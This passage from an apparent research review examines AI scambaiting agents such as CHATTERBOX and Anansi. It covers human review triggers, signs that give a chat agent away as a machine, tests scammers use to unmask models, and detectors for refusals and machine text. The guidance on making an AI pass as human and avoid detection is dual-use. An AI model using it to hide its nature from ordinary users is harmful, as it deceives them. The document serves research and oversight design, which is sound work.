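The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would probably cover a European study like LURE but not a later deployment to disrupt crime. The exclusion for personal use may not help hobbyists, because it only lifts the duties of deployers, the people who use a system. The duty to disclose falls on providers, and a hobbyist who builds an agent may count as one. The personal-use exclusion also wouldn't cover a YouTuber who regularly earns money from scambaiting.

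The Act can also apply to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. It presumably doesn't apply to an Australian agent talking to someone in a scam compound in Myanmar, but an operator doesn't always know where a scammer is.

### What approval costs

LURE also shows the main drawback of message approval, which is that it limits how many conversations a team can run. Yao and colleagues kept to just over 50 so that they could review each one thoroughly. They couldn't read every message if they pursued their ultimate goal, which is to flood criminal networks with bots so that sellers waste time on customers who don't exist.

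More staff would raise the limit, but reviewing drafts carefully enough to take responsibility for them is slow. The earlier estimate of 17 readers for Commonwealth Bank assumed ten seconds per draft, which may be enough to catch an insult or a clumsy sentence. But a reviewer has to read back through the conversation to judge whether the other person is really a scammer or is asking for help. At a minute per draft, the same 6,000 drafts an hour would need 100 people reading at once.

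Supporters of full automation can add that caution can harm people too, since a scammer who isn't talking to a bot may be talking to a pensioner instead. It is hard to say whether approval prevents more harm than it allows in this way. Yao and colleagues don't report any harmful drafts that their review stopped, so even their careful study doesn't show how much harm the review prevented.

Reviewers may also stop reading closely when almost every draft is fine. The operator then still has to wait for each approval, and the reviewer takes the blame for messages they barely looked at. A tired reviewer would probably catch a draft that begins "I am an AI language model", but a friendly message to someone who mistyped a phone number is much easier to miss because it looks ordinary.

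## The case for escalating only flagged conversations

The argument for selective escalation is that most of a scambaiting agent's messages are routine, so people should spend their time on the few that matter. For example, a person should review the agent's reply when a scammer has just asked for a photo, but rarely needs to review a remark about the weather.

Reviewing only flagged drafts can greatly reduce the staff needed. By the earlier estimate, Commonwealth Bank would need 100 people to spend a minute on every draft its bots produce. If a trigger flagged one draft in 20, five people could spend a full minute on each flagged draft. The operator would get careful review of the drafts most likely to cause trouble, with fewer staff than a hasty review of every draft would require. However, any bad draft the trigger missed would be sent without review.

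Selective escalation should also help reviewers stay alert. In the invented example from earlier, 5% of all drafts were bad, but about 30% of the flagged ones were. A reviewer who read only flagged drafts would find about one bad draft in every three or four, instead of one in every twenty.

People's time is probably the main running cost of such a system, because the models are cheap. Spokoyny and colleagues paid about $73 a month for the language model in CHATTERBOX. In their early tests, people chose the best of several drafts for each message, because OpenAI's models and Llama 3 wrote long, unnatural replies and often refused to reveal personal details. Some scammers asked if they were talking to an AI. Choosing by hand "did not scale", and the team relied on it less once newer models followed instructions better. Models have improved a lot since that work in 2025, which strengthens the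 case for sending routine replies without human review.

Gressel and colleagues expect scam gangs to divide the work in a similar way, with software doing the early chatting and specialists still handling the final stage.

### Anansi and its "suspicious or artificial" replies

Anansi, a system used to study fake job offers, is the closest example of escalating a conversation because a reply sounds like a machine. It takes scammers' phone numbers from public fraud reports, sends each one a stock opening message, and lets a language model continue the conversation. The scammer usually passes the supposed victim to a "trainer", who explains how to earn money by completing tasks on a website. Eventually the victim has to deposit cryptocurrency, and the website's customer support provides a wallet address, which Anansi is designed to collect.

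Pitumpe and Rahmati write that they continuously monitor all of the model's conversations, and that a person steps in if its replies "could appear suspicious or artificial". They don't name a detector, count the interventions or report how accurate the trigger was, and the appendix covers only research ethics and a sample persona. It is also unclear whether the monitor held back a bad reply before it was sent or a person tried to correct the problem afterwards.

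The monitor may have been a researcher reading the conversations. The study collected 29,209 messages from scammers over almost ten months, or about 100 a day, which one person could read. In that case, Anansi saved people from writing replies but not from reading the conversations, and we couldn't learn much from its costs about a system in which people read only what software flags.

The study does report how many scammers got through each stage:

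| Stage | Number | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers contacted | 7,028 | 100% |
| Conversation could be started | 5,084 | 72% |
| Scammer answered | 1,901 | 27% |
| Interactions behind the wallet addresses | 521 | 7% |

Most of the 1,944 numbers lost at the start belonged to landlines or to phones that were switched off. The 521 interactions amount to about 27% of the scammers who answered, but the true disclosure rate was probably lower. Pitumpe and Rahmati collected 262 Bitcoin and 209 Ethereum addresses from these interactions, including repeats. That is only 471 addresses, so some interactions apparently produced none. The conversations in their breakdown by messaging app also add up to exactly 521, which suggests that the figure counts longer conversations, not successes. If only interactions that produced an address are counted, the disclosure rate was at most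 25%.

About 1,400 scammers therefore answered but never gave a wallet address. The researchers suggest that some scammers' phone numbers had been shut down. Others may have spotted a bot or lost interest in a slow victim. Nobody knows how many left for each reason, so we can't tell from these figures whether the trigger worked.

The scammers Anansi talked to may also have been fairly easy to fool. Anansi answered messages they had sent to other people, and they carried on even though they had never contacted its numbers. Much of what they wrote came from scripts. One message, asking for the victim's name and age, appeared in 113 conversations. Someone pasting from a script is probably less attentive to the tone of each reply than someone three weeks into a fake romance.

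Pitumpe and Rahmati argue that Anansi can handle many conversations despite needing people, because most conversations end before a person has to do anything. The figures support this for the two steps the software can't do alone, setting up the fake job's tasks and starting contact with customer support. Even if all 521 interactions needed both steps, that would be fewer than four a day.

The argument doesn't work for replies that sound artificial, because the agent can write one in its first message. The monitor therefore has to cover all 1,901 conversations from the beginning.

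### How CHATTERBOX decides when to call a person

CHATTERBOX, which a team at UC San Diego built to study long-running scams, has much more clearly defined triggers. Its 37 personas have accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, where they wait for scammers to write to them. A conversation then goes through these steps:

1. A reviewer looks at the incoming message along with the sender's name and picture, and decides whether to answer. The model isn't involved yet. The reviewer picks a stock greeting, such as "Hi, nice to meet you", and can do this for many senders at once.
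2. A person approves the first ten interactions with each new sender. If the sender doesn't seem to be a scammer, the team ends the conversation.
3. A reviewer can then switch the conversation to automatic replies.
4. Software searches the conversation for phone numbers, which usually mean that the scammer wants to move to another app, and for words that suggest a request for a selfie. If it finds either, it holds the conversation until a person confirms the next step.
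5. After every ten further messages from the scammer, a person has to check the conversation even if nothing has triggered a hold.

At each review, the reviewer sees the whole history, including messages from other apps. They can ask the model for several new drafts, choose one, edit it or write their own. They can also pause the conversation or close it for good. The software sends the message after a random delay, which partly hides how long the review took. The model is also instructed to apologise if the persona has been silent for more than about eight hours.

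Most of these reviews only put the agent on hold, which avoids much of the difficulty of a full handover. When a scammer asks for a selfie, for example, the reviewer chooses from a set of pictures prepared for that persona, optionally suggests a line of text, and lets the agent continue.

The phone number trigger also keeps two personas from talking to the same scammer through one WhatsApp account. To save money, the team used only eight accounts and shared each one among personas with the same first name. If a scammer were already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp, a second Alex on the same account would be hard to explain, so the system stops the second conversation when the scammer asks to move there. It also forbids the agent to give out a phone number, because the model might invent one. The agent asks for the scammer's number instead, and once a person approves the move, the software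 uses a stock message to tell the scammer who the persona is and where they met.

### How much CHATTERBOX did on its own

Spokoyny and colleagues ran CHATTERBOX for seven weeks in July and August 2025. In that time, 4,725 accounts wrote to its personas, and the team talked to 568 of them. Conversations averaged 44 messages and nearly eight days. More than half reached at least 26 messages, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days.

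These averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns. Many of the shortest date from early in the study, when some personas had no WhatsApp account to move to, but others may have ended because the scammer became suspicious. Excluding them makes the system look somewhat better than it was.

People also reviewed a large share of the replies. If an "interaction" means one reply, approving the first ten for each of the 568 scammers could cover up to 5,680 of the 10,480 messages sent by the agent's side, or 54%. If it means a message from either side, ten interactions include only about three replies, because scammers sent roughly twice as many messages as the agent. Approval would then cover about 18%. These figures exclude the later checks. So the deployment was somewhere between selective escalation and message approval, and it doesn't show how the agent would have done if people had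 reviewed only flagged messages.

The early approvals may have been the most valuable, since an agent that arouses suspicion early never gets the payment details. In CHATTERBOX's conversations, cryptocurrency addresses and Cash App accounts typically appeared after 70 or more messages.

The requests that trigger a hold usually come well before that. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of conversations and asked for a selfie in 20%. When they shared a phone number, they typically did so after about 24 messages. A person will therefore probably get involved while the scammer is still deciding how much effort to spend on the victim.

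Conversations that moved to WhatsApp had a median length of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with about 20 for conversations that never moved. The scammer revealed something useful, such as a link, an email address or a payment account, in 37% of the conversations that moved, compared with 17% of all conversations. The people who approved the moves may not have caused these differences, because keen scammers are more likely both to ask for WhatsApp and to keep writing, and a conversation has to last a while before anyone suggests moving it.

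As with LURE, a count of the drafts that reviewers changed would have been more informative, but Spokoyny and colleagues don't report one.

### Event, schedule and appearance triggers

CHATTERBOX and Anansi both call in a person only some of the time, but their triggers differ. CHATTERBOX has event triggers, which respond to something specific in the conversation, such as a phone number, and schedule triggers, which respond to a message count or the passage of time, regardless of content. Anansi's "suspicious or artificial" rule is an appearance trigger, which responds to how the agent's own reply looks.

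Another team could copy CHATTERBOX's triggers fairly easily, using a search pattern for phone numbers, a list of words for selfie requests and a counter that stops at ten. Its word list might differ slightly, but the triggers would behave in much the same way.

Two teams that tried to copy Anansi's trigger could build very different systems. One might flag long sentences and perfect spelling, the other contradictions with the persona. Even if they agreed on the signs, they would still have to decide how artificial a reply must look before a person sees it. To be reproducible, the trigger would need examples of good and bad replies, a threshold, and evidence that reviewers agree on which replies are bad.

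#### What event triggers miss

CHATTERBOX's event triggers respond mainly to what the scammer asks for, so they mostly miss bad answers to ordinary questions. If a scammer asks what the victim had for dinner and the agent replies with a neatly formatted recipe, the exchange contains no phone number or selfie request to trigger a hold.

Keyword triggers also depend on exact wording. One scammer asked for a picture by writing "I want to see you", without using the word "selfie" or "photo". The team could add that phrase to the list, but then "I want to see you succeed" would also set off the trigger. A longer list catches more requests but also causes more false alarms.

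The same event can also mean different things at different points in a conversation. Early on, a phone number usually means that the scammer wants to change apps. Spokoyny and colleagues found that after the move to WhatsApp, phone numbers often came with bank account details. The reviewer should then save the account details rather than approve a move that has already happened.

Some events aren't on any list of things to flag. For example, Nigerian scammers use the word "alaye" to identify each other, so that they don't waste time trying to cheat a colleague. When a scammer used it with CHATTERBOX's agent, the agent said it didn't know the word and asked what it meant. This was a good answer, since most American victims wouldn't know the word either. But the agent produced it without help, and a less innocent reply would also have been sent.

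#### What schedule triggers miss

A schedule trigger picks drafts without regard to their quality. Scammers sent about two messages for each one from the agent, so a trigger after every ten scammer messages comes about once every five replies. If the reviewer checks only the next reply before it goes out, they stop about one in five drafts, whether bad or acceptable, so recall and the false-alarm rate are both about 20%. Precision then equals the share of all drafts that are bad, as it would if the reviewer picked drafts at random.

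The checks are also far apart in time. At the average pace of CHATTERBOX's conversations, a scammer takes over two and a half days to send ten messages. If the agent made a strange remark just after a check, the scammer would have plenty of time to think about it before anyone checked the conversation again.

Schedule triggers are more useful for problems that develop slowly or that nobody expected. A reviewer who reads the whole history may notice that the persona has changed jobs, or that the other person seems lonely and has never mentioned money. A flag based on particular words or odd-looking sentences could miss both problems. The reviewer can still end the conversation or correct the mistake in the next message.

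#### What appearance triggers miss

An appearance trigger can miss replies that sound natural but are wrong, such as the "good morning" sent in the evening during CHATTERBOX's pilots. To catch such errors, a monitor needs the persona's biography, the local time and the earlier messages as well as the draft.

Suspicion can also build up over several replies that would each pass. In a formal model of scambaiting by Satyam and colleagues, each exchange gives the scammer a signal that is green (fits a real victim), yellow (ambiguous) or red (suggests a baiter), and the scammer updates their belief after each one. As an invented example, suppose a scammer starts out 10% sure that the victim is fake, and each reply is one and a half times as likely to come from a bot as from a real victim. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9, and each such reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. The scammer is about 46% sure after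 five replies and 87% sure after ten. A monitor that judged each draft separately might flag none of them.

The agent in this model can observe only the stage of the conversation and the scammer's latest action, not what the scammer believes. A real monitor is in much the same position, but it could check for signs of doubt, such as stalling or a sudden return to basic questions. In the model's "breakdown" stage, the scammer is suspicious but still writing, and this may be a person's last chance to save the conversation.

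An event trigger based on doubt would be worth testing. It would need to do more than search for questions about whether the victim is real, because most of CHATTERBOX's conversations contained such questions at some point. CHATTERBOX has no special trigger for these questions and relies on the persona's instructions to handle them.

#### Combining the triggers

Because these triggers miss different things, an operator has good reason to use all of them. CHATTERBOX combines events with a schedule and has one precise check on the form of its replies. Spokoyny and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote the scammer's next message as well as their own, or added a comment on whether the reply was appropriate. Either would look very odd to a scammer, so the software requires the model to put its reply into a fixed data format and to try again if the result doesn't fit.

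This check is easy to copy and needs no reviewer, but it catches only the most obvious faults. A stiff or oddly cheerful sentence can still fit the format, so CHATTERBOX relies on whoever is reviewing the conversation to notice it.

### BeeSafe AI's version in 2026

Daniel Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, the first two names on the CHATTERBOX paper, have since helped turn the idea into a business. They are among the founders of BeeSafe AI, according to *BeeSafe AI*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The company uses undercover agents to find the accounts that scammers use, and sells the information to banks and other organisations.

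The third founder, Ariana Mirian, spoke about the work on 3 August 2026. The BSides Las Vegas (2026) programme lists her talk as "Victim as a Service", which is also the title of the CHATTERBOX paper, and the design she described sounds very similar to the paper's. SC Media's report on the talk, *Talk to the LLM*, describes a passive system that sends one message at a time and has a review "every 10 steps". After about ten exchanges, it is usually clear whether someone is a scammer or contacted the wrong person by mistake, and BeeSafe AI ends the conversations that began by mistake.

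Mirian said that this process "yields only scammers", but the report gives no count of innocent people who got through or scammers the company dropped. It also doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the reviewing, and it mentions no trigger based on how a reply sounds. Based on the public descriptions, BeeSafe AI hasn't solved the problem that Anansi's trigger leaves unsolved.

The talk covered more than 1,000 conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. In about two-thirds of them, the scammer asked to change apps, typically after about 25 messages. These figures are close enough to CHATTERBOX's that the two sets of conversations may overlap, so the talk shouldn't count as independent evidence that the design works.

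The company's launch announcement, which Y Combinator reproduces, gives a much larger total of tens of thousands of conversations with scammers. It also mentions thousands of accounts used to move stolen money. The profile lists a team of three and doesn't describe any human review. Under CHATTERBOX's old rule, even 10,000 conversations could require 100,000 approvals, or nearly 280 hours of reading at ten seconds each. Three people could manage that over several months, but they would have a strong incentive to review fewer messages as the company grew.

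## What makes a chat agent look artificial to the other side

Anansi calls in a person when a reply could look "suspicious or artificial". Building such a trigger requires knowing what scammers notice, but the evidence from real scammers is mostly anecdotal. Most of the numbers come from study participants, who usually knew that a machine might be present and lost nothing by guessing wrong.

### Signs in the conversation

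The most obvious signs are in the wording. Language models tend to write replies that are too long and polished for a chat, and they overuse stock phrases. In *Honeypot LLM* (Eder, 2025), GPT-4o answered real fraudsters as an elderly woman from a small town in Ohio. When one conversation moved from Instagram to email, the model opened with "I hope this email finds you well" and explained that "we've transitioned from Instagram". Few people would write the second phrase to somebody they had just been chatting with, though plenty write the first. Models can also be too informal. In early tests by Spokoyny and colleagues, Llama 3 tended to lapse into streams of emoticons.

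An agent can also look artificial by knowing too much. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long romance-baiting experiment, the participants who briefly doubted that the agent was human usually did so because it seemed to know about everything.

Timing can give an agent away even if every message is perfect. Gressel and colleagues expected their agent to be exposed if it replied instantly or never started a conversation, so they added delays and a component that could write first after a long silence. CHATTERBOX never writes to someone who has stopped answering. An agent playing a lonely victim might therefore chat with someone for six weeks and never ask why they had gone quiet. A monitor that checks drafts can't detect this because the agent hasn't written one.

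In a longer conversation, the agent also has to remember its persona's details and keep track of time. During pilots, CHATTERBOX's model discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week and ignored gaps of several days between messages. A human might make similar mistakes, and participants in the romance-baiting experiment forgave their partner for forgetting a name. A contradiction in the persona's biography is probably harder to excuse, since people forget a new friend's name more easily than their own job.

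A human victim would hardly ever make the mistakes that break character completely, such as the admissions of being an AI in Bajaj and Edwards' experiment, or the safety remarks and invented scammer messages in some of CHATTERBOX's drafts. A monitor should give these mistakes the highest priority, because a single one can convince an attentive reader that the replies are artificial, while a stock phrase adds only a little suspicion.

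An agent can also look artificial when it fails to send photos, audio or video that the other side asks for. All but one of the fraudsters who contacted Eder's persona on Instagram began with small talk, before asking for gift cards or for photos or videos to prove that she was genuine. CHATTERBOX can send prepared selfies but no audio or video, which its designers list as a limitation.

Synthetic voices are not yet fully convincing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogues, people correctly told humans from machines about 73% of the time. But scammers know from their own work that even a video call proves little. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs routinely use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls with victims.

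### How scammers test their victims

Most CHATTERBOX conversations contained a question that tested whether the victim was genuine. Some were blunt, as when one scammer wrote that there were "a lot of fake people here" and asked if the victim was a real person. Others sounded like small talk. Spokoyny and colleagues count "Still at work?" as a possible test because an agent with a poor sense of time can answer it wrongly.

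Scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations, and CHATTERBOX sent one in 9.4%. Fewer than half of the scammers who asked got a picture, mostly because the system sends pictures only on WhatsApp. It met 84% of requests there, but 44% of all requests came on Truth Social or Bluesky, where the agent had to make an excuse, such as a failed upload. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report whether scammers who got an excuse left sooner than those who got a picture, though they should be able to tell from their records.

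A scammer who uses these tests doesn't necessarily suspect software. The "fake people" could be human scambaiters or other scammers, and a request for a selfie is also normal in a fake romance. Scammers sometimes bring up fraud to look honest. One asked a persona whether it had come across people who scam gift cards or sell courses, which the researchers interpret as preparation for a later request.

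### Tests designed to expose a model

Scammers could also use tests that target the weaknesses of language models. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) compiled 210 such tests in *Are You Human?* to help ordinary people unmask AI scammers, but the same tests could unmask an AI scambaiter. The researchers gave nine leading models of the time the role of a car salesman or a tax scammer, and answered each model's opening message with a single test.

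The collection has 45 "explicit challenges" and 165 "implicit challenges". The explicit ones were small tasks that were easy for people but hard for models at the time, such as counting letters or comparing decimals, and they exposed the model in 78.4% of cases. The implicit ones were meant to make the model follow a new instruction and drop its role as a salesman or tax scammer, and they worked in 22.9% of cases. About 43% of all tests exposed the model in either role when it had no warning about them. When the researchers added a warning about such tests to the models' instructions, the rate fell to 21% for the salesman and 29% for the tax scammer.

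The 78.4% probably overstates how well the tasks would work in a real conversation. The models often ignored the task and kept playing their role, which apparently counted as exposure because they hadn't given the right answer. But a real pensioner might also ignore a request to count letters. In a separate study, people failed 22% of the tasks, even after the researchers rejected the work of 37 of the 93 participants for reasons such as using AI or rushing.

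If we take both rates at face value, a model is about 3.6 times as likely as a person to fail a task (78.4 divided by 22). A scammer who was 10% sure that the victim was a machine would be about 28% sure after the victim failed one task. The scammer would then have good reason to test again but little reason to give up on a promising victim.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since a current model should find the counting and arithmetic easy. Gressel and colleagues warned that models with access to tools might soon make the tasks useless. An agent can also look artificial by answering too well. In another part of the same study, 41 people played the salesman or the scammer, and the researchers concluded that 20 of them were secretly using a language model. These participants had answered fluently in Zulu and Hmong and had written in base64, an encoding meant for computers.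 A monitor for current models should therefore look for both wrong answers and answers that are too good for the persona.

### What people notice in Turing tests

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked the real human only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, they were right 64% of the time. The researchers later ran 15-minute games with models including GPT-5, and UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models pass as human at that length too.

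People did much better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which put people and models together in rooms of four. In 72% of their answers, they named every human in the room and no machines, while a random guess would have been right one time in eight. The prompts and format differed from Jones and Bergen's, so it's hard to say what made the machines easier to find.

Jones and Bergen also classified what the judges wrote. The judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, and directly asked if the other party was human in 19%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training data contains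 so much about both.

Judges most often justified their verdicts by the style of the language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). But the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict were about how someone handled questions, such as always asking one back, or about someone not knowing a thing any AI would know.

Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) shows even more clearly that people can rely on the wrong signs. The researchers ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle with the everyday spoken language. Of the 36 judges, 17 gave the right final verdict, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, 178 in all. The score in the table is the number of right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts, so guessing would give about 0.

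| Main basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Wording, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on wording did worse than chance. They explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts and were right in only two. In the researchers' example, a judge chose the answer with a missing comma and a slangy verb over one that recommended buying bitcoin at 18. The advantage of technical knowledge is less certain, since it rests on 24 verdicts and narrowly misses statistical significance.

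Consistency hardly mattered in the Turing tests, but each judge asked only about five questions. A scam conversation can last for weeks, which leaves far more time for a persona's replies to contradict each other. Scammers also can't compare the persona with a real person in a second window. Turing tests are therefore better evidence of which signs people use to identify an AI than of how often a scammer would be right.

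#### Signs in the text and signs in the reader's mind

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguished the signs in a text from the ones people use. More than 3,800 people each read two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a model. People asked to pick out GPT-5's answer were right about two times in three, while those asked to pick out the human's were right only slightly more often than chance. These rates are rough conversions from the published sensitivity scores.

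The answers still differed enough for a statistical model to tell GPT-5's from people's with 92.5% accuracy, using 12 features such as length, typos and punctuation. GPT-5 used denser punctuation and made fewer typos, but people judging the answers made little use of either sign. They still relied heavily on length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from a person but did not distinguish GPT-5. GPT-5 was not instructed to sound human, so an agent with a persona might show fewer of these signs.

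A scambaiter cares whether the scammer becomes suspicious, even if the reason is a bad one. A long reply may therefore be worth flagging, even though length is an outdated sign of machine writing. Perfect spelling matters less if nobody notices it.

Scammers may notice more than the average participant, however. The frequent chatbot users in Zhao and colleagues' study did pay attention to punctuation and typos when asked to pick out GPT-5's answer. Scammers are probably frequent users too, since all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily operations. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy, so it's unclear how much this experience helps.

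People also mistake humans for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which judges identified the human participants as human only 66% of the time. One forum thread in *RealityTest* is titled "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI". A scammer who asks whether the victim is a bot may not have noticed a mistake, and might ask a human scambaiter the same thing.

### Why silence doesn't show that a scammer noticed

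A scammer's silence is unreliable evidence that they spotted the machine, and researchers can't ask real scammers at the end of a conversation whether they did. In Eder's records, 368 of the 903 conversations had no more than two messages. But most of the 903 were by email, and the system found its first contacts in a database of scam emails, so some of the accounts may already have been out of use.

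Eder reports, without giving a count, that most conversations ended when the fraudster discovered that the bank details were wrong or got tired of waiting for a payment or a completed form. A fraudster might conclude from wrong bank details that the victim is fake, but not that a machine wrote the messages.

Scammers also drop real people. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs give up on targets who have little money, seldom reply, keep having doubts or don't bond emotionally. A persona with a badly paid job might lose a scammer within a few messages, even if it sounds human. Any of these reasons, or a closed account, could also explain the eight conversations that broke off in the LURE study by Yao and colleagues.

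Sometimes the agent's side ends the conversation. In one pilot conversation, CHATTERBOX's team broke off after 28 days without installing the fake trading app that the scammer was pushing. The scammer responded, "I'm very worried about you". Counting this conversation as a detection would be wrong, because the scammer apparently still believed the agent was a person.

Scammers who suspect a machine may also stay in the conversation, as some did even after Bajaj and Edwards' model identified itself as one. Sending another scripted message takes them very little effort, and the suspicion may pass. In the romance-baiting experiment, nearly all the participants who doubted the agent later decided it was human.

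Silence can be a misleading sign that a scammer has detected the chat agent. Suppose that 20 out of 100 scammers realise they are talking to a machine and 10 of them leave, while 32 of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons. Only 10 of the 42 silent scammers would have noticed the machine, so treating silence as detection would have a precision of 24% and a recall of 50%.

Silence is more informative when an operator compares two versions of an agent. For example, the software could randomly assign new scammers to an agent that answers at once or to one that waits. Scammers also go silent because their accounts are closed or the victim seems unpromising, but these causes should affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in how many go silent would probably be due to the delay. The operator would learn which version kept more scammers talking, but not whether they took the faster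 agent for a machine or just found it strangely eager.

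## How well software detects artificial-looking replies

A monitor that checks drafts has to predict how a scammer will react to them. The simplest monitors search for forbidden phrases or count repetitions. Others estimate whether a machine wrote the text, use a second language model to assess the draft, or look for signs of suspicion in the scammer's messages. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods, but rarely on conversations with real adversaries. Many of the tests also measure whether software can recognise machine-written text, which is the wrong test for this purpose because every reply a chat agent drafts is machine-written.

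### Rules for refusals and forbidden phrases

A rule is a search pattern with an action attached. For example, if a draft contains "I am an AI language model", the software discards it and requests another. That rule alone would have caught the worst drafts in Bajaj and Edwards' experiment. CHATTERBOX's format check is also a rule.

Refusals are harder to catch because a model can phrase them in many ways. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect them: a list of typical phrases, a small classifier trained on examples, and a general language model that judges whether the answer is a refusal. Safety researchers often need to count refusals, so several teams have compared these methods with human judgement.

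For *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), researchers hand-labelled a model's answers to 50 harmful requests. A phrase list caught 36% of the refusals and raised no false alarms. A safety classifier caught 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. These rates fit a split of 25 refusals and 25 other answers, which would mean the phrase list caught 9 refusals and the classifier caught 21.

Phrase lists did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where they agreed with the human consensus on 90% of answers, against 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), agreement was 80% on 200 answers, and the list found too many refusals instead of too few. The results depend on which phrases are on the list and how the model normally refuses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) adds that phrase matching relies on refusals that follow a standard template.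 A model playing a persona might refuse in the persona's own slang, which no standard list would contain.

A scambaiting agent would also set off many false alarms. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of an answer that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", which a phrase filter would count as a refusal because of the word "sorry". A sympathetic victim often writes such things. The phrase "I can't" would also cause false alarms, because Spokoyny and colleagues instruct their agent to invent problems with payment apps, such as a forgotten password, so that the scammer suggests another way to pay. Even the word "AI" could cause one, since a victim accused of being a bot might well answer "lol no im not an AI".

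It therefore makes sense to keep the rules narrow and use a language model to look for the refusals they miss. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which tested models playing roles in long conversations, a model and a human annotator agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 49 of 50 cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.96 out of 1. Software probably detects refusals better than any other kind of artificial-looking reply.

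### Repetition scores

Siadati and colleagues propose a score called message freshness, which measures how much of a message's wording is new:

freshness(m, n) = |G(m, n) − H| / |G(m, n)|

G(m, n) is the set of all n-word sequences in message m, and H is the set of sequences the same side has used in earlier messages. The vertical bars mean "the number of". A score of 0 means every sequence has appeared before, and 1 means they are all new.

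Suppose the agent has sent only one message, "could you provide the bank account number", and now drafts "could you send the bank account details". Three of the draft's six two-word sequences are new ("you send", "send the" and "account details"), so its freshness is 3/6, or 0.5. With four-word sequences, the same draft scores 1, because none of its four sequences has appeared before.

If the agent had also sent "please send the account details" earlier, "send the" and "account details" would be old too. Only "you send" would be new, and the same draft's score would drop to 1/6, or about 0.17. The history keeps every sequence, so a reply's score can only fall or stay the same as the history grows.

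A fixed freshness threshold is hard to use. In the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, average freshness across both sides was 0.158 for two-word sequences and 0.669 for ten-word sequences. A monitor that held every message scoring below 0.1 on two-word sequences would have held nearly 47% of messages.

The growing history also makes it harder to compare phases. Two-word freshness was 0.122 in the phase when operators could edit drafts and 0.174 in the phase without edits. Siadati and colleagues conclude that operators prefer consistent wording. But if the phase with edits came second, as its name "Mode II" suggests, the longer history may explain some or all of the difference.

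The score also counts repetition that the scammer never sees, because the history covers all ten fake victims and each scammer normally reads messages from only one. "Could you please provide the bank account details" appeared in many conversations, but a scammer who reads it once has no reason to find it repetitive. Scammers also repeat themselves, and their four-word freshness of 0.540 was not far above the fake victims' 0.415.

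Siadati and colleagues write that overusing templates "may risk early detection by scammers", but they don't test whether messages with low freshness drive scammers away. A version of the freshness measure that counted only long sequences within one conversation would be closer to what a scammer notices, but it would still miss a stiff phrase the first time the agent used it.

### Detectors of machine-written text

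The two main types of detector for machine-written text are trained classifiers, which learn from examples of human and machine writing, and probability-based detectors, which need no such training. Probability-based detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since models tend to choose likely words. The simplest averages the log-likelihood of each token (a word or part of a word). Binoculars compares how predictable the text is to two related models, and DetectGPT checks whether small changes to the text make it less likely.

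#### Why a few words carry little evidence

A person and a model might both write "yes im at work", so no detector can tell much from it. Longer texts give a detector more chances to pick up small differences in word choice. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive how much text a detector needs if its score is an average over tokens:

n = (1/ρ) · [(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

In this formula, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of those scores. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the user will accept, and z₂ on the recall they want. The factor ρ is below 1 when neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information.

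In a simulation, Janga and Zhan set the gap between the averages to 0.25, both standard deviations to 1 and ρ to about 0.54. For 80% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, z₁ is 2.33 and z₂ is 0.84, which gives about 298 tokens. Random variation in the average score is about 0.43 at 10 tokens, much larger than the gap of 0.25, but only about 0.08 at 300 tokens. Because the formula squares the gap, a detector needs four times as much text when the gap is half as large.

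They also tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, using machine text from two small open models. The table shows recall when the detectors mistakenly flag about 5% of human texts.

| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

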